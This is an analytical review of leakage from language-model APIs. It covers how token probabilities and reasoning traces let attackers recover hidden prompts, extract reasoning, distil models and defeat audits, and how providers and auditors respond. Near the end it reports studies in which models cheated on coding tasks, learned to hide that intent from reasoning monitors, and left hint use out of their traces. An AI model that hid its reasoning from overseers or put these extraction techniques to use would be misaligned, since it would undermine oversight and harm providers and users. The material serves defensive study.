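| What the attacker sees | General instructions | Requests for code | Conversations testing helpfulness and harmlessness |
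|---|---|---|---|
| Answer text, using a 2024 method by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| All probabilities for one token (Morris and colleagues) | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| Probabilities over 64 tokens (Nazir and colleagues) | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

When Morris and colleagues trained an inverter on answer text, it recovered no prompt exactly, which made text look far safer than probabilities. Much of this gap came from the weakness of that attack. The 2024 method, which also uses only text, did almost as well on general instructions as an attack using all the probabilities for a single token, and twice as well on code. Probabilities have a clear advantage only over longer stretches of output. Nazir and colleagues recovered 24% of general instructions from the probabilities for one token and 41% from those for sixteen, probably because models tend to echo different parts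 of a prompt as they write.

Recovery was lower on Llama 3.1 8B, the newest model they tested. With 32 tokens of output, they recovered 33% of general instructions, compared with 45% for Llama 2 Chat under the same conditions. They suspect that more thorough safety training explains the difference, but didn't test this.

These rates describe what an attacker can do after obtaining the probabilities, but obtaining them from a closed service may be the harder part. Nazir and colleagues use the low rank of the model's outputs to reduce the number of log-probabilities they need per token from the vocabulary size, V, to slightly more than the model's width, d. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they estimate that they need about 4,600 instead of 100,277. If a service reveals four values per query, a model of width 4,096 still takes about a thousand queries per token, or about 66,000 for 64 tokens.

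Training the inverter takes far more queries. It needs outputs for 2 million known prompts, and collecting 16 tokens of each output would take 33 billion queries at the same rate. An attacker could train on an open model instead, but inverters transfer poorly between models. Nazir and colleagues scored each guess by the words it shares with the original prompt, where 100 is a perfect match. An inverter trained on Llama 2 scored 38 against Mistral 7B, a model from another developer, while the text-only method scored 61. The danger is therefore greatest for a company that puts a private prompt on a publicly available model, because attackers can train on their own copy without sending the company any queries.

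System prompts were much harder to recover. On one collection, Nazir and colleagues' method scored 38 and the text method scored 25. On another, the scores were 34 and 32, a difference within the margin of error. The researchers attribute the difficulty to training that discourages models from revealing system prompts. Unfamiliar material is probably also part of the problem, since retraining on only 50 examples raised the scores to 51 and 44, though even a guess that scores 51 could easily miss the line about refunds.

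Text-only attackers also have an advantage against system prompts, because they can collect replies to many different questions while the prompt stays the same. The threat model in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) gives the attacker several outputs for each system prompt but only one for each user prompt.

### Top-k limits, rounding and noise

A provider that wants to keep some of the benefit of probabilities can show fewer of them, make them less precise or restrict what users may change. The table gives costs relative to a service that shows the top five probabilities and lets users control scores.

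| Measure | What it hides in one reply | What repeated queries recover | Rise in queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show only the top token's probability, with limited score control | All but one value | All values, less precisely | 4 times |
| Show no probabilities, but keep score control | All values | All values | 15 times |
| Show the top k, without score control | All but k values | No known way to get the full list, as of 2024 | No attack to measure |
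| Round the probabilities | Small differences | Finer digits, if users have score control | Not measured |
| Add noise | Exact values | The average, if the noise changes each time | Depends on the noise |

If users can adjust token scores, the size of k, the number of token probabilities returned per query, matters little in principle. Raising k from 5 to 20 would cut the number of queries needed to recover the full output for a 100,000-token vocabulary from 25,000 to about 5,300, but the attack works even when k = 1.

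Without score control, a small k protects the full prompt well. Morris and colleagues found that their inverter performed poorly until it had almost all 32,000 probabilities. A small k protects individual facts less well. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), classifiers given only the top 20 logits predicted many attributes of the input that the query wasn't about, doing better than chance with as few as 100 data points. If a travel company's refund rule behaves like these attributes, the company can't rely on a top-20 limit to hide it.

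Rounding helps only when the differences it needs to hide are small. When the refund rule moves the probability of a "yes" from 0.4 to 0.6, rounding to the nearest tenth hides nothing. If the two probabilities were 0.52 and 0.48, both would become 0.5, and the attacker would have to infer the rule from sampled answers. Carlini and colleagues tested low precision only in the model's weights, storing those of LLaMA 7B in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. This changed neither the width they found nor the number of queries. Their experiment doesn't show how well rounding the returned probabilities would work.

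If the noise changes with every query, an attacker can repeat a query a hundred times and average the results to make the error ten times smaller. Carlini and colleagues therefore tested noise that stays the same when a prompt is repeated, and found that more of it made their copy of the model's final layer less accurate. This noise protects a yes/no secret less, because the attacker can reword the question to get new noise.

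In the refund example, suppose the provider adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the log-odds of "yes" for each rewording. An attacker who knows what 0.6 and 0.4 mean could reduce the chance of error to one in a thousand by averaging 59 noisy values. Without noise, the attacker would need only one value, while a majority vote over sampled answers would take 235. The noise therefore forces the attacker to make many more queries, but a noisy probability is still more useful to them than a sampled answer. Honest users would also see a true 50% reported as less than 27% or more than 73% about a third of the time.

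Some noise is accidental. Finlayson and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's API gave slightly different outputs for the same query, perhaps because different machines handled it. They could tell the versions apart and sort the replies by version, but with four versions, they estimated that getting one full output would take 133,000 queries instead of 25,000.

Removing logit bias is the most effective single change against these attacks. It also prevents legitimate uses, although Carlini and colleagues note that a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of them. They also warn that other settings, such as an unrestricted decoding temperature, might leak the same scores.

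Anyone can estimate token probabilities by sampling, even without special settings, but this works only for likely tokens. Measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10% takes about 100 million samples, and much of the information inverters use comes from tokens this rare. Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof way to protect a prompt is to return text alone, generated at a temperature of zero. Text-only attacks have since succeeded, so "foolproof" is too strong.

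### Which targets are most exposed

Token probabilities add the most when a secret affects the scores in a regular way but rarely changes the chosen word. For example, if a model leans slightly towards "yes", one exact probability can replace hundreds of sampled answers. The model's width also affects every output, but ordinary answers don't reveal it, and an attacker who can neither see probabilities nor adjust scores has no known way to calculate it by this method. The gain for user prompts is smaller but well measured. The best attacks recover two to eleven times as many exact prompts as the text-only method.

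The effect of logits on jailbreaks is harder to judge, because the tenfold fall in queries that Kaneko and Baldwin report also covers attempts to extract system prompts and unlearned articles.

Token probabilities pose less risk to training text. Liu and colleagues count text as extracted only when the service outputs a protected passage, and displaying probabilities doesn't make a given prompt more likely to produce one. The probabilities can still help an attacker notice that a prompt has come close to producing the passage. If the passage's next word is among the top 20 candidates, the attacker sees it even when the model picks another word.

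An attacker trying to steal the model can use token probabilities to recover its final layer, but almost nothing about the earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the final layer, and left open whether such attacks threaten developers more than ordinary distillation does.

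## What do reasoning traces add, and does hiding them help?

A reasoning trace can reveal private data that the answer leaves out, the material or rule behind a refusal, and problem-solving methods that a competitor can train its own model on. Hiding the trace makes all of these harder to get, but not impossible, because reasoning can appear in answers and researchers have read reasoning that providers had encrypted. Showing a summary instead seems to protect a model's skill much better than it protects a short secret such as the travel company's refund rule.

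### Private data in the trace

A model deciding whether it may disclose something often writes it in its reasoning trace first. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) measured how often this happens, using profiles of 20 invented people with 26 items of personal data each. A model received one profile, a task such as booking a restaurant table, and a question about one item. It had to decide whether the task justified sharing that item, and was told to use placeholders instead of real values while reasoning.

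The eight reasoning models mostly ignored this instruction. DeepSeek-R1 used a placeholder in 5% of its traces and the others in about 1% or fewer. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of traces contained at least one real item, and for six of the models close to half did. These rates may overstate leakage in everyday tasks, because every prompt asked about a particular item. In about three quarters of the 100 leaking traces the researchers read, the model had simply restated a single value.

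*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* tests a setting closer to a deployed service, with assistants for organisations such as a hospital or a tax office. Their system prompts contained three people's records and a rule against showing one person's data to another. Turning on reasoning reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's replies that leaked data in the answer from 55% to 42%, but 65% leaked something in either the answer or the trace. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked data in its answers, but half its replies exposed protected records when the trace was included. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference to any of them.

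Longer reasoning widens this gap between answers and traces. When Green and colleagues forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers free of improper disclosures rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share of traces containing private data also rose, by about 12 points.

They also tried replacing every private value in a finished trace with a placeholder before the model wrote its answer. On average, the models then shared 8.1 percentage points fewer of the items they should have shared, and their privacy score improved by only 3.1 points. The models became less useful because they had to answer from the censored trace. A provider that only wants to protect the trace from readers could censor the copy it displays and let the model answer from the original. The answers would stay the same, but readers would still see any private value in the trace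 that the censoring program missed.

### What a trace reveals about a refusal

In one published example, the hospital assistant's reasoning trace contained another patient's social security number and the conclusion that it must politely refuse. The answer was a polite refusal, but anyone who could see the trace could read the number.

Hiding the trace doesn't fully prevent leakage, because the reasoning also determines when the model refuses. When users asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B checked the diagnosis in its reasoning, then refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. If half of the people have a diagnosis, seeing whether the model refuses leaks 0.19 bits, while a trace that names the diagnosis leaks the full bit. The database auditor has the same flaw, because its decision to refuse also depends on the secret.

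A trace can also show how a model interprets its rules. When Apertus, a Swiss open model, broke the confidentiality rule, its reasoning often treated the rule as covering only the fields that the user hadn't asked about. An attacker who reads this reasoning learns where the rule fails without having to work it out from the answers by trial and error.

Finally, a trace can contain the forbidden content itself. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered harmful information from Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning, although the visible answer was harmless. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Green and colleagues cite earlier studies that found the same pattern in open models such as DeepSeek-R1. Panfilov and colleagues say developers have a reason to tolerate it, because training a model to keep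 harmful content out of its reasoning could make the reasoning less useful for monitoring.

It is less certain how much a visible trace speeds up a jailbreak, because only one of Kaneko and Baldwin's seven models was trained to write traces.

### How few traces can train a model

A competitor needs few reasoning traces to copy a model's skill if it chooses them well. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected traces from Google's Gemini, whose API returned them at the time, and used 1,000 of them to train Qwen2.5 32B, an open model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

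They tested the resulting model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students. The number solved rose from 8 (26.7%) to 15 (50.0%). Forcing the model to reason for longer raised it to 17, while Gemini itself solved 18. On a test of 198 advanced science questions, the score rose from 49.0% to 56.6% without forcing longer reasoning.

An attacker would probably need more than 1,000 queries to get 1,000 traces as useful as these. Muennighoff and colleagues first collected traces for 59,029 questions, then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. A random 1,000 worked much worse, and the full set was not much better than the chosen 1,000. An attacker could do some of the selecting in advance, for example by dropping questions that an open model already solves. But the researchers also favoured questions with long traces, and an attacker can't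 know a trace's length before querying the model. A similar attack would therefore take between 1,000 and 59,000 queries.

An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the chosen solutions correct. The student probably learned a habit of working through problems more than new mathematics, which would explain why 1,000 traces were enough. If so, a competitor whose model lacks the underlying knowledge can't expect the same gain from that many traces. The experiment only compared different selections of traces, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement a competitor could have got from answers alone.

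### Distillation campaigns reported in 2026

Providers treat distillation as a threat, and OpenAI gives it as the reason for its restrictions on encrypted reasoning. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 150,000 of these exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

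That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account. A per-account limit that could stop such a campaign would have to be very low and would restrict honest customers first. An attacker's query budget is the total across all the accounts they control, so the provider has to recognise which accounts belong together. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect coordinated accounts and attempts to elicit reasoning.

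Only part of this activity targeted reasoning traces. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts got Claude to write out step-by-step reasoning for finished answers, and Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's traces. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 16 million exchanges served this purpose. The rest may have collected ordinary answers, code and tool use, which hiding the trace doesn't protect. OpenAI told a US congressional committee in a letter on 12 February that Chinese actors had "moved beyond chain-of-thought (CoT) extraction" to combinations of synthetic data, data cleaning and further training on preferences, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

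In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They list extracting reasoning among the more advanced tactics.

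These statements are good evidence that large campaigns took place, but weaker evidence of what the campaigns achieved. Anthropic based its attributions on account data that outsiders can't check, and it uses the findings to argue for export controls on chips. The agencies claim that distillation is the core of the companies' AI development, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures don't quantify how much China's AI sector depends on it.

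### When hidden reasoning reaches the answer

Hiding the reasoning trace works only if the model keeps its reasoning out of the answer, which models don't always do. Green and colleagues found that models included reasoning in 5.55% of answers on average, and the worst model did so in 26.4%. They also attacked both the trace and the system prompt, and in 24.7% of cases the extracted reasoning contained at least one private item that the extracted prompt did not.

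Spills can also happen later in a conversation if the service keeps earlier reasoning in the model's context. In the tests with confidential records, the experimenter removed a record from the system prompt after the first reply, leaving it only in the earlier reasoning. Olmo 3 7B Think then repeated part of the record in 8 of 57 conversations.

Reasoning can make the answer itself leak more, which a provider can't prevent by hiding the trace. Apertus 8B leaked protected data in 69% of its answers without reasoning and 79% with it.

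In *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret*, Lu, Tsai and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that try to make a model write its hidden reasoning into its visible reply. A model asked for its reasoning may just invent a plausible explanation. To distinguish real reasoning from invention, the researchers used open models, whose internal traces they could record, and applied four criteria to compare three texts: the internal trace from an ordinary request, the internal trace during the attack, and the reasoning visible to the attacker.

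The table gives results for Qwen3 14B. Overlap is the ROUGE-L score, where 1 means identical wording. The baseline is a plain request to repeat the reasoning.

| Criterion | What it checks | Attack | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural validity | Replies with separate reasoning and answer | 78% | 96% |
| Exposure fidelity | Overlap of visible reasoning with internal reasoning during the attack | 0.62 | 0.14 |
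| Behaviour preservation | Overlap of internal reasoning with the ordinary trace | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Behaviour preservation | Final answers that match the expected one | 34% | 39% |
| Functional utility | Average test score of a student trained on the visible reasoning (26.0 before training) | 31.5 | Not tested |

The attack exposed much of the model's internal reasoning, but it also changed that reasoning. The visible reasoning had an overlap of only 0.32 with the ordinary trace. This is weaker evidence against the attack than it seems, because the internal trace had an overlap of only 0.40 even after a plain request. Shared wording is also a rough measure, since two traces can take the same steps in different words. The student's improvement is better evidence that the exposed text had value, although invented reasoning could also have helped the student.

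The overlap between visible reasoning and the ordinary trace varied widely between models. It was 0.36 for Gemma 4 31B but 0.09 for the largest Qwen3 model. Two prompt-based defences had little effect. A third defence, extra training, cut the exposure fidelity of Qwen3 32B from 0.64 to 0.16, but the share of matching answers also fell, from 33% to 17%. Lu and colleagues measured this fall only under attack, so the effect on honest users is unknown.

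The experiments attacked open models with a protective system prompt, not commercial services, and assumed that the service would remove the reasoning trace. Claude, GPT and Gemini may have filters and training that these models lack. Still, the results show that removing the trace from the display is not enough if a user can get the model to write it again.

### Encrypted reasoning that outsiders could read

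In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues found that outsiders could recover readable text from the encrypted reasoning of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers had no originals to compare with, but the length of the recovered text closely followed the number of reasoning tokens that the providers reported, so the reported counts helped confirm that the recovery was nearly complete.

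The weakness mattered for privacy because developers publish records of their sessions with AI agents, often with the encrypted reasoning still attached. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 such sessions and read 315,320 blocks of reasoning. A language model labelled 367 items in them as personal data and 182 as credentials, such as passwords and access keys, but these totals include benchmark sessions with invented people. The reasoning from real users' sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens, 7 private keys and 30 personal email addresses.

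Only 0.3% of reasoning blocks contained a leak, but 4.9% of sessions had at least one block that did. Of 704 leaked items that the researchers found in the reasoning from real users' sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible conversation. The other 64 (9%) appeared only in the encrypted reasoning.

Those 64 are the most troubling, because the users had no way to find them. Some may have come from the model's memory of earlier conversations, and others may have remained after a user deleted them from the visible text. Asking an agent to remove secrets could make things worse, because the model sometimes listed them in its hidden reasoning while working out what to remove. Panfilov and colleagues also showed that an attacker could plant instructions in an encrypted block, where a person continuing a shared session couldn't see them.

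A cryptographer, Matthew Green, had reported the underlying weakness in May. By his account, the providers did not accept that it had security implications. After Panfilov and colleagues reported their results, all three providers acknowledged the report, and by August the same attacks no longer worked. The researchers don't describe what each provider changed. They propose several protections, each with a price:

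- The provider can keep the reasoning on its own servers and give the customer only a random reference number. This removes the encrypted copy altogether, but the provider has to store far more data.
- It can tie each encrypted block to one account and one conversation. A stolen block is then useless elsewhere, but legitimate features such as switching models or shortening a long conversation become harder to build.
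- It can delete the reasoning after each reply. Nothing remains to steal, but the model can't draw on its earlier work.

OpenAI's limits on moving encrypted items are a form of the second protection. Even with these measures, a model has to read its earlier reasoning to use it, so while that reasoning is in context, its secrecy depends partly on the model refusing to repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise users never to treat encrypted reasoning as confidential storage, and to remove it from any session they publish if the agent had access to private information.

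### What a summary still carries

A summary lets a provider show some of the reasoning without showing all of it. If the program that writes the summary receives only the trace, the summary can't contain more information about a secret than the trace does, but it can contain just as much if the secret is short. "The request falls outside the refund period" could summarize a long trace and reveal the travel company's rule as completely as the trace would. A long chain of intermediate steps doesn't fit into a few sentences, so a summary should protect a model's skill better than it protects a yes/no fact.

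Lu and colleagues' experiments support the first half of this comparison. They trained the same student, Qwen2.5 7B, on different kinds of material from two teachers and tested it on mathematics and programming. The table shows the student's average score across the five tests, using the strict score where the paper gives two.

| What the student trained on | Teacher: Qwen3 14B | Teacher: Qwen3 32B |
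|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| The teacher's internal traces | 32.2 | 32.9 |
| Traces exposed by the attack, correct answers only | 31.5 | 31.4 |
| Summaries of the traces | 26.0 | 25.1 |
| Traces rebuilt from visible output | 25.9 | 25.9 |
| Answers alone | 15.2 | 14.7 |

Summaries gave the student no advantage on average. Exposed traces were almost as useful as the internal ones, so an attacker who gets around the hiding of traces gets most of their benefit.

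In tests by Lu and colleagues, training on exposed traces raised the student's average score by about a fifth compared with the untrained student. They also report that exposed traces were 2.09 times as good as answers alone, but this ratio overstates the benefit of traces because training on answers alone made the student worse. Its score on one set of 500 mathematics problems fell from 71.0% to about 25%, probably because it learned to skip the working. The researchers also chose the best version of each student by its scores on these same tests, which inflates the scores of every trained student.

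Competitors can try to get around a summary by training a second model to write a plausible reasoning trace from the question, the answer and, if available, the summary. The table's average shows no benefit from this because a gain in mathematics offsets a loss in programming. With rebuilt traces, the student scored 20.0% on AIME 2025, higher than with any other material, but its programming score fell from 15.8% to 9.2% with one teacher and to 2.6% with the other.

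Rebuilding worked better in an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues, described by Panfilov and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues trained the same student model on 10,000 questions using the visible output of GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 76.0% on the 500 mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% after training on answers alone. Lu and colleagues measured the untrained student at 71.0%, so if the two tests are comparable, the gain over no training was about 5 percentage points, smaller than the 7.6-point gain over training on answers alone. Summaries therefore make distillation harder but don't prevent it, at least in mathematics.

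Hiding reasoning traces disadvantages users who want to know how a model reached its answer. In one case that Panfilov and colleagues examined, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described an orderly solution to a competition problem, but the recovered trace began with the model recognising the problem and stating the answer before working anything out. They report a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but give no count, and their comparison relies on recovered text that nobody could check against the original.

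A provider could instead show a full trace but change its wording or steps so that a student learns less from it. But a developer looking for an error needs accurate, complete steps, and a student learns from those same steps. False steps would mislead the developer, and a competitor could discard some of the spoiled traces by checking their final answers. In Lu and colleagues' experiments with the smaller teacher, keeping only traces with correct answers raised the student's average from 29.9 to 31.5. Anthropic says it is developing safeguards that make Claude's output less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". The announcement does not include the method or any measurement of how the safeguards affect those customers.

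## What is lost when signals are withheld?

Withholding token probabilities hinders outside auditors less than it did in 2025, because tests that use only text can now detect a changed model for a few dollars a year. Reasoning traces are harder to replace. Without them, customers can't check the steps behind an answer, and outsiders have to trust the provider's account of what its own monitors find. A provider can partly make up for this by giving selected people more access, but they can't tell from a special account what ordinary customers receive.

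### Is this the model the customer paid for?

Suppose the travel company pays for a large model. The provider or a reseller could save money by serving a smaller model instead, or a quantised version that stores the weights at lower precision and so needs less memory. The company would see only text either way.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in places where the official services don't operate. The study found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one service) from three popular resellers. Eleven failed a check that identifies a model by its style of reply, and three more differed substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google and about 37% through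 the resellers. Such checks can show which model is probably answering but can't prove it, and the 14 services not tested may be better or worse.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of audit as a test between two hypotheses, that the replies follow the advertised model's distribution or that they don't. An attacker trying to learn a yes/no secret faces a similar choice, so in both cases the number of queries needed depends on how much evidence each reply gives. But the attacker in the refund example knows how the assistant behaves under both rules, while the auditor knows only how the advertised model behaves and has to detect any departure from it.

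Cai and colleagues found almost no evidence of quantisation in the text that models produced. Their classifiers, trained to tell four models from their quantised versions, were between 48.7% and 51.7% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time. Quantisation also barely changed benchmark scores. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its quantised version scored 77.8%. A customer who pays for the full model but gets the quantised one may lose little quality, but still pays for computation that the provider didn't do.

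A provider can also swap the model on only some requests. When a fifth of the replies came from a quantised model, a test that compared samples of text detected the swap no more often than chance. The inverse-square rule for weak signals applies here too, so if the two models are similar, detecting a one-fifth swap takes about 25 times as many queries as detecting a complete swap.

Cai and colleagues found that token probabilities are the strongest signal available without special hardware for checking whether a provider is serving the model it advertises. However, the probabilities vary slightly with hardware and software, and the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model for comparison, so closed models can't be checked this way. The provider can also stop returning the probabilities.

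### The price of noticing a change

An auditor without a copy of the model can still detect changes to a service by comparing its current outputs with earlier ones. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the auditor sends a single letter, asks for one token and records the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. The log-probabilities vary even between identical requests, partly because the server processes other customers' requests at the same time. The auditor therefore collects ten replies before a possible change and ten after it, averages each token's log-probability within each group, and measures the gap between the averages. To test whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor shuffles the 20 replies into new groups many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large.

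The researchers compared this test with two text-only tests on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. The AUC in the table is the probability that a test gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Tokens per test | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 48 | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Comparison of text samples | About 49,000 | 0.670 | $146 |
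| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | About 220,000 | 0.878 | $332 |

The yearly costs are based on GPT-4.1 prices and correspond to one reply per prompt per hour, so a full test uses 20 hours' worth of replies. The log-probability test was cheaper and more sensitive. It reliably detected the removal of one weight in a thousand, while the comparison of text samples did so only when half the weights were removed.

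Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of these were real changes. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details and two didn't reply. The test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware, and at least one detection probably reflected a superficial change in how the service displayed tokens.

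The greater obstacle is access. Of 710 endpoints that they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, only 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities.

### Text-only tests catch up

The thousandfold difference in cost arose largely because the earlier text-only tests were weak. Weak early attacks on hidden prompts had similarly made text look safer than it was. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) search for prompts on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a decoding temperature of zero, tiny variations in the computation decide which token appears, so repeated requests produce both. Even a slight change to the weights tends to break the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time.

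The test sends five such prompts three times each. If the tied tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model gives three matching replies to a prompt a quarter of the time, and does so for all five prompts only once in 1,024 tests. Fifteen one-token replies can therefore give strong evidence of a change without any token probabilities.

In experiments on nine open models, this test reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while the best earlier text-only test reached 0.88 for $67. The $2.20 covers 15 replies an hour, but the $0.14 for log-probabilities covers only one. Ten log-probability replies an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, so with similar numbers of replies, the thousandfold cost advantage of log-probabilities shrinks to less than twofold. This comparison is rough because the two papers used different sets of altered models.

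The text-only test also works on more services. The researchers found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 inexpensive endpoints. They couldn't run the test on two others because the service hid the reasoning trace, which contained the first token the model generated. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One company's public change log confirmed one of these, a switch from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion.

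A text-only audit can also catch a reseller that uses another model altogether. Models differ in which number, letter or colour they pick most often when asked to choose one at random. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences as a fingerprint. It puts five such questions to a reseller 50 times each and compares the choices with 1,000 stored replies per question from a trusted copy of the claimed model. The 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models priced in the paper, which include GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

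For each of those four, the audit gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. That average covers 15 possible substitutes and only one honest service, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. At that rate, an auditor who repeated the test every day would wrongly accuse an honest reseller about twice a month. Changes to the system prompt or decoding settings can also cause false alarms. Every substitute was a distinct model, so the result doesn't show that the audit could detect a quantised version of the same model.

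A provider can defeat any of these tests if it recognises the audit's questions and answers them with the genuine model. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, chips that can prove to a customer which program and weights they are running. In their trial with a small model and 64 simultaneous requests, using this hardware reduced tokens generated per second by 3% and increased the wait for the first token by 16%. This approach requires the customer to trust the chip's manufacturer and the provider to agree to use the chips.

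### What customers and leakage auditors lose

Token probabilities save honest developers the same repeated sampling that they save attackers. But customers mainly want to know whether to trust an answer, and a token probability measures how likely the model is to write a word, not how likely the resulting statement is to be true. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares two sets of monitors on Mistral 7B's solutions to mathematics problems. One set used the probability of the least likely token in each step as a warning sign. The other used a separate model trained to grade reasoning steps. At settings where the second set caught more than 90% of errors, the first caught about half.

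A model that grades reasoning has to read the steps, so a customer who gets only the final answer can't use one. For catching errors in the reasoning, losing the steps is therefore worse than losing the token probabilities. A summary is a poor substitute because it may misrepresent the reasoning.

Auditors who look for memorised training text lose more when token probabilities are withheld. Suppose a model gives each token of a 50-token protected passage a probability of 0.8, given the tokens before it. The model then produces the whole passage about once in 70,000 attempts. An auditor who can see the probabilities could calculate this rate directly by feeding in the passage one token at a time and multiplying the 50 probabilities. Liu and colleagues also estimate the risk without waiting for the text to appear, using the rank of each correct token among the candidates. Using probabilities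 this way helps an auditor, who already has the passage, more than an attacker who is trying to discover it.

### Reasoning as evidence of misconduct

A reasoning trace can also reveal that a model is cheating or planning to. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when models reason in human language, overseers have a chance to notice an intention to misbehave. The paper calls this opportunity fragile because further training or new designs could produce reasoning that people can't follow.

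Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and answers. But when the researchers trained the monitored model heavily against showing bad intentions in its reasoning, it learned to hide them and continued to cheat.

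A provider can run such a monitor without showing the trace to anyone else. Publishing traces could even make the monitor less useful by giving the provider a motive to train the reasoning to look presentable.

Outsiders are in a weaker position because they depend on the provider's report. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. A company has little reason to invent a result that reflects badly on its product, but customers can't check how far monitorability fell because they don't see the reasoning traces.

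Even a full trace may leave out what determined the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models on multiple-choice questions with added hints. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

At such rates, a model's admission that it used a hint is strong evidence that it did, but its silence is only weak evidence that it didn't. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model used a hint. If the model admits using hints 25% of the time when it has used them, and never falsely claims to have used one, a trace that doesn't mention the hint lowers the auditor's estimate only to 7.7%. The experiment may understate what traces reveal about more complicated misconduct, because a model can follow a hint without working through any steps. Korbak and colleagues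 expect reasoning to be more informative on tasks too difficult for the model to do without writing down its intermediate steps.

### More access for fewer people

A provider can disclose more to some people than to others. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send queries. With access to weights and internal calculations, they can run stronger attacks, trace a failure to its cause and fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also argues that auditors should see documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. To limit the risk of leaks, it suggests technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as having auditors work on the company's premises.

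The next table shows one way to divide access into three tiers.

| Who | What they see | What they can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with an account | Answers, and perhaps summaries or a few token probabilities | Whether the service has changed | Attackers see the same signals |
| Vetted researchers | Token probabilities and full traces, under a query limit | Memorised text, private data in traces, the accuracy of summaries | Their service may differ from the public one |
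| Evaluators embedded in the company | Weights, internal tests and records of what the service returned | The provider's own monitoring and its claims about the public service | They depend on the company for access |

Vetting makes rich signals less dangerous because it limits how many people can combine them. A provider can check a few hundred researchers individually, but not the thousands of accounts that a distillation campaign can use. A vetted researcher's account can still be stolen, and a provider that alone decides who qualifies can exclude its critics.

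The middle tier also doesn't let auditors verify that customers get the model they pay for. A provider that can identify auditors' requests can answer them with the genuine model and everyone else's with a cheaper one. Auditors can check for this only by sending requests that look like ordinary traffic or by inspecting the provider's systems. Detecting model changes therefore requires a signal that every customer receives, though that signal can now be text.

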